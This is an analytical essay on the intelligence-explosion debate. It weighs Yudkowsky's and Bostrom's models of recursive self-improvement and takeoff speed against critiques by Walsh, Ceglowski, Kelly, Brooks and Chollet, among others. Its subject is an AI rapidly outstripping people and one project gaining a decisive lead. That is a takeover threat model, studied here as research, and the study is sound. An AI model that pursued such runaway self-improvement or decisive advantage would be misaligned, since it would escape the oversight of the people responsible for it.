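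Yudkowsky accepted that slow instruments could hold an AI back, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's nuclear reactor. He speculated that the AI could get around them by working out how proteins fold and ordering custom ones to build tiny machines. He concluded that faster hardware would probably not be a key factor in an intelligence explosion.

His first evidence about numbers was another chess game, which Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine badly, so one well-integrated AI might compete with a large population. He later added a note saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and that this weakened the evidence "substantially".

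He saw the same inefficiency in science, where the number of researchers had grown enormously without, in his judgment, faster progress. He suggested that problems might be getting harder or that discoveries might have to come one at a time, and acknowledged that in either case, AIs working in parallel would not do much better than human scientists. He thought it more likely that scientific institutions waste effort in ways that a single AI would not. He had no data to separate these explanations, and wrote that this kind of sociology was not really his field. A skeptic could cite the same slow progress as evidence that recalcitrance rises.

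### One project or many

Large returns could go to a single AI project or to the whole economy. Yudkowsky noted that China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent. China grew faster because it could cheaply import knowledge other countries had already produced. But hominids' genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees, and hominids pulled further ahead.

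AI projects might separate in the same way if their systems were too different to exchange improvements, or if developers kept their discoveries secret. If the systems were similar and their owners traded freely, those behind would catch up. Yudkowsky leaned toward a single winner, mainly because he expected returns so large that a lead of a few days could be decisive. His view therefore depends on the size of the returns, which is itself in dispute.

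Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. Together with Hanson's arguments, this persuaded Yudkowsky that growth spread across many projects, rather than concentrated in one, was "not completely unthinkable". Such growth could still leave people behind, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. A critic who shows that no single AI will outpace all the others has therefore answered only part of his case.

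### The request for return curves

Yudkowsky proposed that each side first write down its own return curves, meaning formulas that relate what someone invests in intelligence to what they get back, and say which curves history had already falsified. Researchers would then build a common model to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Finally, they would assign probabilities to all the remaining curves, a much more ambitious task that he thought might never be finished.

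His own evidence suggests how this could work. Someone who believes that equal steps in intelligence always require exponentially larger brains has to explain why human brains are only four times the size of chimpanzees'. Someone who believes that chips get harder to improve as they get faster has to explain how engineers with unchanged brains made exponential progress for decades. The second person could answer that Intel kept raising its research spending. But performance grew faster than spending, so they would also have to argue that chip performance is the wrong measure of intelligence.

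One of Yudkowsky's own arguments did not meet this standard. He had suggested that a mind smarter than people would find opportunities nobody had foreseen, which should raise its returns. He admitted that this argument seemed impossible to defeat and was therefore insensitive to the facts, but said his case did not depend on it.

*“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, described the subject as an open problem in the institute's research program. Yudkowsky estimated that the full project would take at least a PhD thesis and perhaps a funded team. He had not done the formal modelling, but he was already confident of the answer because he thought history had falsified most regular curves that would not lead to an explosion. If a trustworthy model contradicted him, he wrote, he would probably expect to find a mistake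 in it, but he would try not to demand more proof than he did of results he liked. He expected the first models to return "Dunno" or, less probably, to support his view.

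## When critics wrote against the singularity, whose version did they attack?

By the end of 2014, critics of the intelligence explosion had two detailed arguments to answer, Yudkowsky's report on returns and Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speeds. The best-known critiques for general readers appeared between 2009 and 2017. Two came out before either text, and most of the later ones were mainly about a looser idea, "the singularity".

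### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work, and the group met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, which they described as computers beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves.

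That is a fair one-line summary of Good's idea. But the only futurist Horvitz and Selman named was Kurzweil, and they gave no reasons for the skepticism. The panelists wanted scientists to explain to the public why they felt comfortable, yet the interim report doesn't include that explanation, so there is no argument to check against Good's premises. Some panelists also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to distinguish its different kinds. Yudkowsky's three cases, published four years later, are one attempt at this.

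In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings too alarmist and had noticed that they came from outside the field. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to machine perception starting to work, not to any argument about self-improvement.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

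In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves named Vinge and Kurzweil as their opponents, then concentrated on Kurzweil's timetable. They accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, broke Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves instead expected a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their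 main example, that the brain's neural structure "is getting harder" to understand "as we learn more".

Allen and Greaves's argument is about the years before the first human-level machine. Good's explosion starts after that, so it could still follow if the machine arrived in 2145. A complexity brake might also slow down machines that improve machines, which Bostrom would call rising recalcitrance. But to rule out an explosion this way, Allen and Greaves would have had to argue that the difficulty of further improvement rises faster than the machines' ability to deal with it.

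Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, although the article's title was a play on the book's. Allen and Greaves cited only one of his works, a 2001 essay called *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer critics of his earlier work, including people who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. Allen and Greaves made similar objections. By Kurzweil's account, then, they attacked a claim he had made but ignored replies that had been in print for six years.

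Safety writers had little at stake in this exchange. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) had listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoffs", in which the transition takes years and people may not agree on when it began. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accused Kurzweil of cherry-picking technologies that fit his curves.

### Walsh's six arguments

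Walsh presented *The Singularity May Never Be Near* at a workshop in February 2016. He defined the singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth. He was therefore close to Bostrom on everything except speed, which Bostrom discusses in his chapter on takeoff.

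Walsh doesn't discuss that chapter. He cites Bostrom's 2014 book once, to support the statement that Bostrom "has predicted a technological singularity" and considers it a threat to humanity. When he quotes Bostrom, he uses an older article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He doesn't cite Yudkowsky.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) addressed all six of Walsh's arguments. He pointed out that he had published nearly the same objections in 2015, though he leaned towards thinking an explosion would happen. Some people who worry about AI still have such doubts. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, but he thinks the possibility is credible enough to prepare for.

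Walsh argued that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He adapted the dog from Vinge, who believed in the singularity. Yampolskiy suggested that a dog might learn chess if someone could train it for thousands of years, but admitted that this was speculation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't rely on speed alone, so their arguments don't depend on Yampolskiy being right.

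**Human intelligence is not special.** Walsh saw no reason why runaway growth should start at exactly the human level, and asked whether that meant the level of an average person or of the cleverest person ever. Bostrom agreed that the human level isn't special, and concluded that progress would go straight past it. His crossover depends on how much of the design work the machine does, whatever its level on a human scale. Yampolskiy defended the idea that human intelligence is special by arguing that people, like computers, can in principle carry out any computation. But an ordinary laptop, which cannot design its successor, can also do that given enough memory and time.

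Walsh later improved this argument in his book *2062*, in a passage extracted on Scroll.in. He reasoned that the tipping point is unlikely to lie below human intelligence, because people could then have simulated such a machine and started the process already. But it might lie so far above human intelligence that people cannot build a machine that reaches it. Walsh thus identified a gap in Good's argument, since a machine could surpass its makers and still be unable to improve on itself.

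Walsh considered his meta-intelligence argument one of his strongest. He accused proponents of the singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. He quoted Chalmers's statement that people could probably improve a learning algorithm soon after it had produced human-level AI, and asked why that should be likely. Deep learning had made machines much better at recognizing speech, he argued, but it was people who had improved deep learning, with difficulty.

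This objection targets the proportionality thesis, which the argument does depend on, but the evidence for it is weaker. A speech recognizer doesn't surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's machine does, and Yampolskiy replied that AI research is one of those activities. Bostrom also expected people to do most of the work of improving AI before crossover, so the fact that they did all of it in 2016 doesn't count against him. Yampolskiy still called this "probably the strongest" of the six objections, because nobody knew whether a superintelligent system could improve its own intelligence.

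**Limits and computational complexity.** Physics limits every machine, and no computer can solve some problems. Walsh conceded that human intelligence need not be near the limit, but added that the limit need not be far above it either. An explosion in Bostrom's sense requires only that intelligence can rise far above the human level. Yampolskiy replied that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems. Walsh would have a stronger case if designing better AI were a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially, but he didn't argue that it was.

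### Halving gains and the harmonic series

The remaining argument, about diminishing returns, comes closest to Bostrom's model. Walsh says the idea of a singularity "typically supposes" that each generation improves by a constant fraction, but he gives no source. That assumption fits Chalmers's proportionality thesis but not Bostrom's model, in which recalcitrance can rise or fall as the machine improves. Nor does it fit Yudkowsky, who described in detail how self-improvement could fizzle out. Chalmers had also listed diminishing returns as an objection in 2010. Walsh cites that article but doesn't address what Chalmers wrote about them.

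Walsh's example is a system in which each generation "only improves by half the last change". He concluded that it will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and the first gain is g, the total is

1 + g + g/2 + g/4 + … = 1 + 2g

Walsh left out the size of the first gain, and the limit is 2 only if that gain is one half. A first gain of 0.1 gives a limit of 1.2, and a first gain of 1 gives 3. But his main point, that a system can improve itself forever and never pass a fixed ceiling, holds for any first gain.

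Yampolskiy replied with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Its terms keep shrinking, but their sum eventually exceeds any finite number. The table compares the two patterns, both starting with a gain of one half.

| Machine | Intelligence if each gain is half the last | Intelligence if gains follow the harmonic series |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 2.08 |
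| 11th | 1.999 | 3.02 |
| 83rd | Just below 2 | 5.00 |
| 12,367th | Just below 2 | 10.00 |

Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, but he did not show that gains in AI would follow the harmonic series or any other series without a ceiling. Even if they followed the harmonic series, the result would hardly be an explosion. At one new machine a day, intelligence would take 34 years to increase tenfold. Each further unit of intelligence takes about 2.7 times as many machines as the one before, so if every machine takes the same effort to design, recalcitrance rises exponentially. Yudkowsky used the word "fizzle" for a case that also grows without limit when all the returns accumulate.

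Yampolskiy added that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improved, and concluded that it was "just as possible" that returns would not diminish. He was describing what could happen, and gave no evidence of how likely it was. In his 2015 paper, he had written that diminishing returns would set in quickly.

Neither man explained why gains should shrink at a particular rate, but the writer Ramez Naam did in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The next gain would be 19 percent, from the square root of 1.41, and later gains would keep shrinking, so the successors would approach twice the first AI's intelligence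 but never exceed it. Naam's ceiling follows from a claim about how hard design is, which researchers could in principle check.

Walsh came close to such a claim when he borrowed the complexity brake from Allen and Greaves. Even if AI systems improved exponentially, he wrote, the difficulty of the problems they had to solve to become more intelligent might increase even faster. That would stop an explosion in Bostrom's model. Walsh's only example was theoretical physics, which some people think is slowing down in this way.

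Walsh changed little when *AI Magazine* published his article in 2017. The revised version has a new abstract and omits a remark that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities. It keeps the sentence about a constant multiplier, the halving example and the references to Bostrom. Walsh did not answer Yampolskiy's reply, which may have come too late, although Yampolskiy thanked him for encouraging him to write it.

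In the extract from *2062* on Scroll.in, Walsh wrote that proponents behave as if the singularity were "a logical certainty". Good gave grounds for that description when he wrote "unquestionably", but Bostrom did not, since he allowed for a slow takeoff.

### Ceglowski's six premises

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, did name Bostrom's book as his target. In a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence* (2016), he listed the premises he thought Bostrom needed:

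- Thinking minds exist.
- The brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle copy it.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, and some may be far smarter than people.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An AI would operate on the time scale of electronics, even when redesigning itself.
- Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

Ceglowski's list lets a listener see exactly where to disagree, which is rare in a popular talk, but it omits how hard each improvement would be. An AI with fast hardware and a strong wish to improve would still stall if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rose steeply enough. Ceglowski quoted Bostrom on nanofactories that make nerve gas and Yudkowsky on human values, but he didn't mention what either had written about the returns on self-improvement.

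Ceglowski's example was a robot comedian. Its designers go home for the weekend, and by Monday it has made itself so funny that everyone who hears it dies laughing. He told his audience that this was a "caricature" meant to vaccinate them against the argument. It caricatures only the fastest takeoff that Bostrom considered.

Two of Ceglowski's objections bear on the missing premise. He argued that nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery and keep operating on it to become a better neurosurgeon, because brains are too interconnected. If AI is like that, a machine may have no component that it can improve over and over. He also observed that successful AI in 2016 came from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left nothing to tweak "short of retraining on even more data". Both are reasons to expect high recalcitrance. Bostrom had already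 published a partial answer to the second, since he counted more knowledge and more computers among the ways a machine could improve.

Yudkowsky had already discussed two more of Ceglowski's arguments. Ceglowski argued that intelligence belongs to whole civilizations, so Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a chip. He also thought an AI would need a long childhood among people. That could delay the first AI, but, as Yudkowsky had noted, later ones might copy its skills.

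Other parts of the talk concern different claims. Ceglowski described a brilliant roommate who mostly played video games, to argue that an intelligent machine might not bother to improve itself. Yudkowsky had set aside the question of what an AI would want, and an AI could improve itself because its owners told it to. Ceglowski's stories about cats that won't get into carriers address whether intelligence brings control over others. Much of the rest is about the effects of believing in superintelligence on people in Silicon Valley. Those effects could be as bad as he said even if Bostrom were right about takeoff speeds.

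### Kelly and Brooks on endless growth

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly attributed five assumptions to believers in a superhuman AI takeover: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general-purpose, that engineers can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He named several famous people who worry about AI, but didn't show that any of them held all five beliefs.

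Bostrom's case doesn't require AI to be improving exponentially already, and a machine could leave people far behind without having unlimited intelligence. Kelly had reason to know that even Kurzweil didn't mean infinity, because Kurzweil (2006) had told him so in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to an earlier essay of Kelly's. Kurzweil explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to an infinite quantity.

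Kelly mentioned a graph in Bostrom's book that shows intelligence as a single line from small animals to geniuses. He objected that intelligence has many dimensions: squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, and calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. This is a good criticism of the graph, which has no units. But it doesn't refute Good's argument, which is about a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, however many dimensions intelligence has. Kelly also denied that any one machine could do this, arguing that engineers always have to trade one ability against another. But self-improvement needs only the abilities that go into AI research, and Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

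Kelly did question one opponent directly, asking Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels and that "it requires exponentially more complexity to add each additional layer". Kelly took this to mean that effort was growing exponentially while output rose one step at a time. If a level is the right unit of intelligence, Kurzweil had conceded that recalcitrance rises very steeply.

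Kelly's strongest objection is to what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Cells grow at their own pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider. He applied this to AI itself, because improving it takes experiments, data, and trial and error. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in 2013 and tried to answer it. Kelly didn't discuss that answer, but his point about AI experiments is serious, because the need for them could slow every round of self-improvement. He put the chance of a singularity at "greater than zero" and supported work on making AI friendly.

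The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) defined his target more precisely, describing the singularity in a blog essay as an AI that becomes better than people at AI research and then takes off with the help of "an unending Moore's law". The idea of AI surpassing human AI researchers is close to Good's claim, but the reliance on Moore's law is closer to Kurzweil's. Brooks also mocked an unnamed "prophet" whose followers expect the singularity in 2029. If he meant Kurzweil, he had the date wrong, because Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, not the Singularity.

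Brooks mainly attacked "exponentialism". His example was the $400 iPod, whose storage doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. The same trend would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the largest iPhone had 256. Customers had stopped needing more storage once it could hold their whole music library. He added that exponential growth can also reach a physical limit, and that some trends that look exponential never were. He argued that the success of deep learning was an isolated event thirty years in the making. These points count against a forecast based on trend lines, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had based his argument on such a forecast.

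Two of Brooks's other points are about speed. He noted that factories keep equipment for decades, while software companies release new features almost hourly because doing so costs them next to nothing. Yudkowsky's distinction between delayed and prompt improvements is based on the same contrast. Brooks also wrote that superintelligent machines won't surprise anyone, because people will first have years of experience with less capable ones. This directly contradicts a fast takeoff, but he gave no reason why the intermediate stage should last long, and Bostrom had given five reasons why it might not.

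Brooks argued that self-improving AI was far off because no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student could after a month of classes. AI systems have long since surpassed that student. The shorter version of his essay, which most readers probably saw, is MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). It mentions the singularity only in passing and doesn't describe self-improvement.

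### The target of each critique

The last column gives the premise that each critic came closest to damaging, whether or not the evidence was good enough.

| Work | Version attacked | Yudkowsky (2013) or Bostrom (2014) cited? | Premise hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Intelligence explosion in general, with Kurzweil as the named futurist | Neither was in print | None, because they reported no arguments |
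| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Kurzweil's timetable | Neither was in print | Science will advance fast enough to produce human-level AI by 2045 |
| Walsh, 2016 and 2017 | Self-redesign followed by exponential growth | Bostrom, once, but not on takeoff speed | More intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability |
| Ceglowski, 2016 | Bostrom's book, reduced to six premises | Bostrom, but not on takeoff speed | An AI can keep finding parts of itself to improve |
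| Kelly, 2017 | A composite of five beliefs | Bostrom, for a graph of intelligence | Thinking is the main bottleneck in improving AI |
| Brooks, 2017 | AI that does AI research, plus endless Moore's law | Neither, in the magazine version | Past exponential trends will continue, which only Kurzweil needs |

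## Did Chollet answer the argument, and did Yudkowsky answer Chollet?

Yudkowsky answered François Chollet almost line by line. In November 2017 Chollet, a Google engineer who created the popular neural network library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which has also circulated with the milder "implausibility" in its title. That December, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes about three dozen passages from the essay and comments on each.

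Chollet began closer to the safety writers' argument than Kelly or Brooks had. His essay opens with Good's 1965 paragraph, as Oberbrunner points out in *Morning Coffee*. It also describes a "seed AI", slightly better than people at general problem-solving, which designs better AIs and soon surpasses human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant when he coined "seed AI" in 1998. But Chollet doesn't name Yudkowsky or Bostrom in any of the passages quoted in Yudkowsky's reply, even though he uses Yudkowsky's term in one of them.

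Chollet's case has four parts:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain solves problems only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone won't raise intelligence very far.
2. No single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Civilization may eventually do so, but one superhuman AI will be no more able to do it alone than one person is.
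3. Civilization already improves itself, because people use its tools to build better tools.
4. Civilization's progress is roughly linear, because an improvement in one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Better AI will join this process without changing its character.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet supported the first part with the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

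A small case shows why the theorem is true. A program sees two flips of a coin and has to guess the third. If all eight sequences of three flips are equally likely, heads and tails follow each opening pair equally often, so every rule the program could use is right half the time.

Real problems have patterns, and Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule of succession to show why this matters. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. After four heads and no tails, for example, the probability of tails is one in six. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to that figure within a few dozen flips, and the rule works just as well for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. But it can't detect that a sequence alternates between heads and tails, which a person sees at once. So some methods are more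 general than others in a world with patterns, even though no method would do better than the rest in a world without them.

This means the theorem fails as an argument against superhuman AI, and leaves only the modest point that every intelligent system is better at some problems than at others. Chollet put it that way himself in a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, saying that all intelligent systems have "some degree of generality". An intelligence explosion doesn't require more than that, since a machine good at AI research and little else could still improve AI. When Fridman asked about an explosion of ability at one specific task, Chollet said it was "probably possible to some extent", but neither man asked whether AI research might be such a task.

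### The brain in a jar

Chollet accused believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical writer, himself and Bostrom included, who thought problem-solving could happen independently of the environment. His 2013 report supports him, because it discusses how slow instruments and factories could hold an AI back. Chollet's charge, as he phrased it, is a strawman. Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as a single quantity, so anything a machine needs from its surroundings has to appear as recalcitrance. Chollet could fairly have made the weaker argument that recalcitrance rises quickly when only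 the brain improves.

Yudkowsky's better answer was that Chollet had not shown that a mind needs a lot of experience before it can deal with a particular problem, though he agreed that it needs some. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. Feral children don't show how much a mind has to get from its upbringing either. Children have always grown up among other people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could manage without them.

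### Geniuses, chimpanzees and Go

Chollet wrote that if brains set the limit on what people achieve, those with the highest IQs would solve problems others thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky thought human brains were too alike to support this inference. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, and it could hardly have contained a complex mechanism theirs lacked. If such a mechanism needed ten parts, and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favor the parts.

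Yudkowsky asked why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the best human mind as a guide to the best possible one. But it doesn't show how much of the human advantage comes from brains, because people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains and no rockets. Chollet had used that period as an example, writing that a gifted person then probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Yudkowsky answered that if opportunities do come one after another, a more powerful intelligence might still use them much faster.

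Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's argument about single brains, which is that billions of people have lived and none has designed a greater intelligence. He called this "a purely empirical statement." In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay, one reader objected that this reasoning would count against the possibility of solving any unsolved problem.

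Yudkowsky's counterexample was the board game Go. Players built up their knowledge of it over many generations, and no one could have worked it all out alone and then beaten the best professionals. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started from the rules, played against itself for three days and surpassed every human player. So one system can outdo a civilization's accumulated effort in at least one field.

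AI research differs from Go in ways that matter to this argument. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are fixed and every game has a winner, but testing a new training method usually requires training a model. People also designed AlphaGo Zero, and it improved only at Go. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the fast progress in Go had involved nothing he would call a seed AI, and that someone could perhaps find a counterargument.

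He also brought back Kasparov's win against the World Team, without the caveat he had added to his 2013 report.

### Bottlenecks and recalcitrance

Chollet's fourth point is his most important, because it concerns what Bostrom called recalcitrance. He explained it most clearly in the 2019 interview, where he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he thought science makes only linear progress while consuming exponentially growing resources. The first people in a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have to learn more before they can contribute, coordinate with more colleagues and buy more expensive equipment.

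In Bostrom's equation, if exponentially growing effort produces steady progress, then recalcitrance rises exponentially with each equal step of progress. A machine whose effort grew only in proportion to its intelligence would then progress more and more slowly. Yudkowsky had described this outcome, a fizzle, in 2013. Chollet argues for it briefly, but he offers the record of science as a whole as evidence.

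That record doesn't show what would happen if AI suddenly increased the effort. Suppose research effort has doubled every 20 years while progress stayed linear, so each 20 years' worth of progress has needed twice as much effort as the last. Suppose AI then multiplies the effort by 1,000, and it stays at that level.

| Progress, in years at the old pace | Time needed with 1,000 times the effort |
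|---|---|
| 20 | 11 days |
| 100 | 11 months |
| 140 | 3.7 years |
| 200 | 30 years |
| 240 | 118 years |

Progress stalls, as Chollet expected, but only after a century's worth has arrived in less than a year. If that progress took AI from human level to far beyond it, the takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's sense. To rule this out, Chollet would have to show that most of the extra effort would be wasted because researchers would be waiting for something else.

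One of Chollet's explanations weakens his case. In the interview he suggested that progress stays linear partly because the scientific community expects it to. When progress slows, easier discoveries become available and someone steps in to make them. If resources adjust this way to keep progress steady, we can learn little from the steady record about how fast progress would be if resources grew much faster.

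### How much of research is thinking?

Chollet did claim that extra thinking would make little difference, writing that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky called this startling. He imagined AI researchers running 1,000 times as fast inside a computer, with access to other computers but unable to do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI might advance 50 times as fast, rather than 1,000, because the researchers would spend some time waiting for results.

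The answer depends on how much of researchers' time goes to waiting. Suppose the waiting takes as long as it does now, and everything else runs 1,000 times as fast. If waiting takes up 2 percent of their time today, progress becomes about 48 times as fast, close to Yudkowsky's guess. At 20 percent it becomes 5 times as fast, and at 90 percent only 1.1 times. Chollet's claim requires a share near 90 percent. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for a share near 2 percent, though he added that fast-thinking researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

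Speed may also be less useful than he assumed. *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ernest Davis about a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Davis's intuition was that this man, working 1,000 times as fast, would write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great breakthrough. This is a problem for anyone who equates speed with intelligence, but less so for Yudkowsky's example, which speeds up the good researchers along with the bad.

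Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. If the estimate is even roughly right, human labor was a significant bottleneck.

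Other writers still disagree about how much the remaining bottlenecks matter. *Lossy self-improvement* lists friction among the reasons a self-improvement loop might lose efficiency, and forecasts progress that is "more linear than exponential". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of training data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

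### Is scientific progress linear?

Chollet wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was progressing no faster than in 1920. In the interview he cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries and found no upward trend in the ratings over the past century or so.

Experts' ratings of discoveries are hard to interpret because the result depends on the scale. Chollet had also written that computers were only incrementally more useful than in 1992, despite exponential growth in transistors and programmers. The LessWrong reader answered that people tend to perceive exponential gains as equal steps, so linear growth in usefulness is compatible with exponential growth in performance. Experts could be rating discoveries in the same way.

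Yudkowsky didn't use this reply. He "broadly" agreed with Chollet about recent history and, as in 2013, blamed institutions, or "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot". He still gave no evidence for this, and said elsewhere that explaining what was wrong with science would take a much longer discussion. This is the least supported part of his answer, and the gap matters because bad institutions and rising difficulty would both produce the record Chollet described, but only rising difficulty would also hold back an AI.

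Chollet had written that researchers need longer and longer training and work in narrower and narrower fields. In reply, Yudkowsky returned to his point that AIs, unlike people, could copy what they know. Copying would save the time spent on training but not the cost of equipment, and it wouldn't help if few discoveries were left to make. Yudkowsky allowed that physics might be running out of discoveries.

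The claim about mathematics is out of date. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, along with a series of other results, all within ten days. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. A computer can check a proof, as it can check who won a game of Go, so this speedup may not carry over to fields that depend on slow experiments.

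### World GDP

Chollet also denied that any complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes this. He is right. Personal investing, one of Chollet's own examples of a self-improving system, is also a counterexample, because money earning compound interest grows exponentially.

The same example gives less support to an intelligence explosion. World output grew partly because there were more workers, machines and schooling, so its growth doesn't show that a fixed amount of research effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement. Yudkowsky instead concluded that every input the economy needs must have kept pace with growth, or else people found a way around the shortage. This counts against Chollet's view that bottlenecks always stop exponential growth. But a machine that improved only as fast as the world economy grows would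 have a slow takeoff.

Yudkowsky recognized that feedback loops differ in speed. He pointed out that neutrons in a nuclear weapon also form a self-reinforcing loop, so the slowness of other loops should not reassure anyone. This is a fair warning against assuming that AI will grow like an economy, but it gives no reason to think that AI will grow explosively.

### Aaronson and Barak

In *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Chollet's essay had "profoundly annoyed" him. He considered the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and irrelevant to the limits of AI, and answered the argument about high IQs by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He found "some valuable critiques" in the essay but nothing close to what computer scientists require before they call something impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

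The title with "implausibility" removes part of this objection, but Chollet still writes very confidently, for example that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". Aaronson's summary was unfair in one respect. He said Chollet argued that self-improving intelligence is impossible because humans don't recursively improve themselves, but Chollet had argued that civilization does improve itself, only slowly.

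Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, read the essay because of Aaronson's post and liked it more than he had expected, though he rejected the title. He agreed that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. But he thought that scientific progress was accelerating because scientists build on earlier results, and that simulating many average people at high speed would speed it up further. He therefore accepted Chollet's feedback loop but denied, without offering a measurement, that its output was linear.

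Barak complained mainly that writing on AI risk treats algorithms as a new species. He said the fear of an intelligence explosion included the idea that AI would become conscious. Like Good's argument, Bostrom's model of takeoff and Yudkowsky's account of returns do not need that premise.

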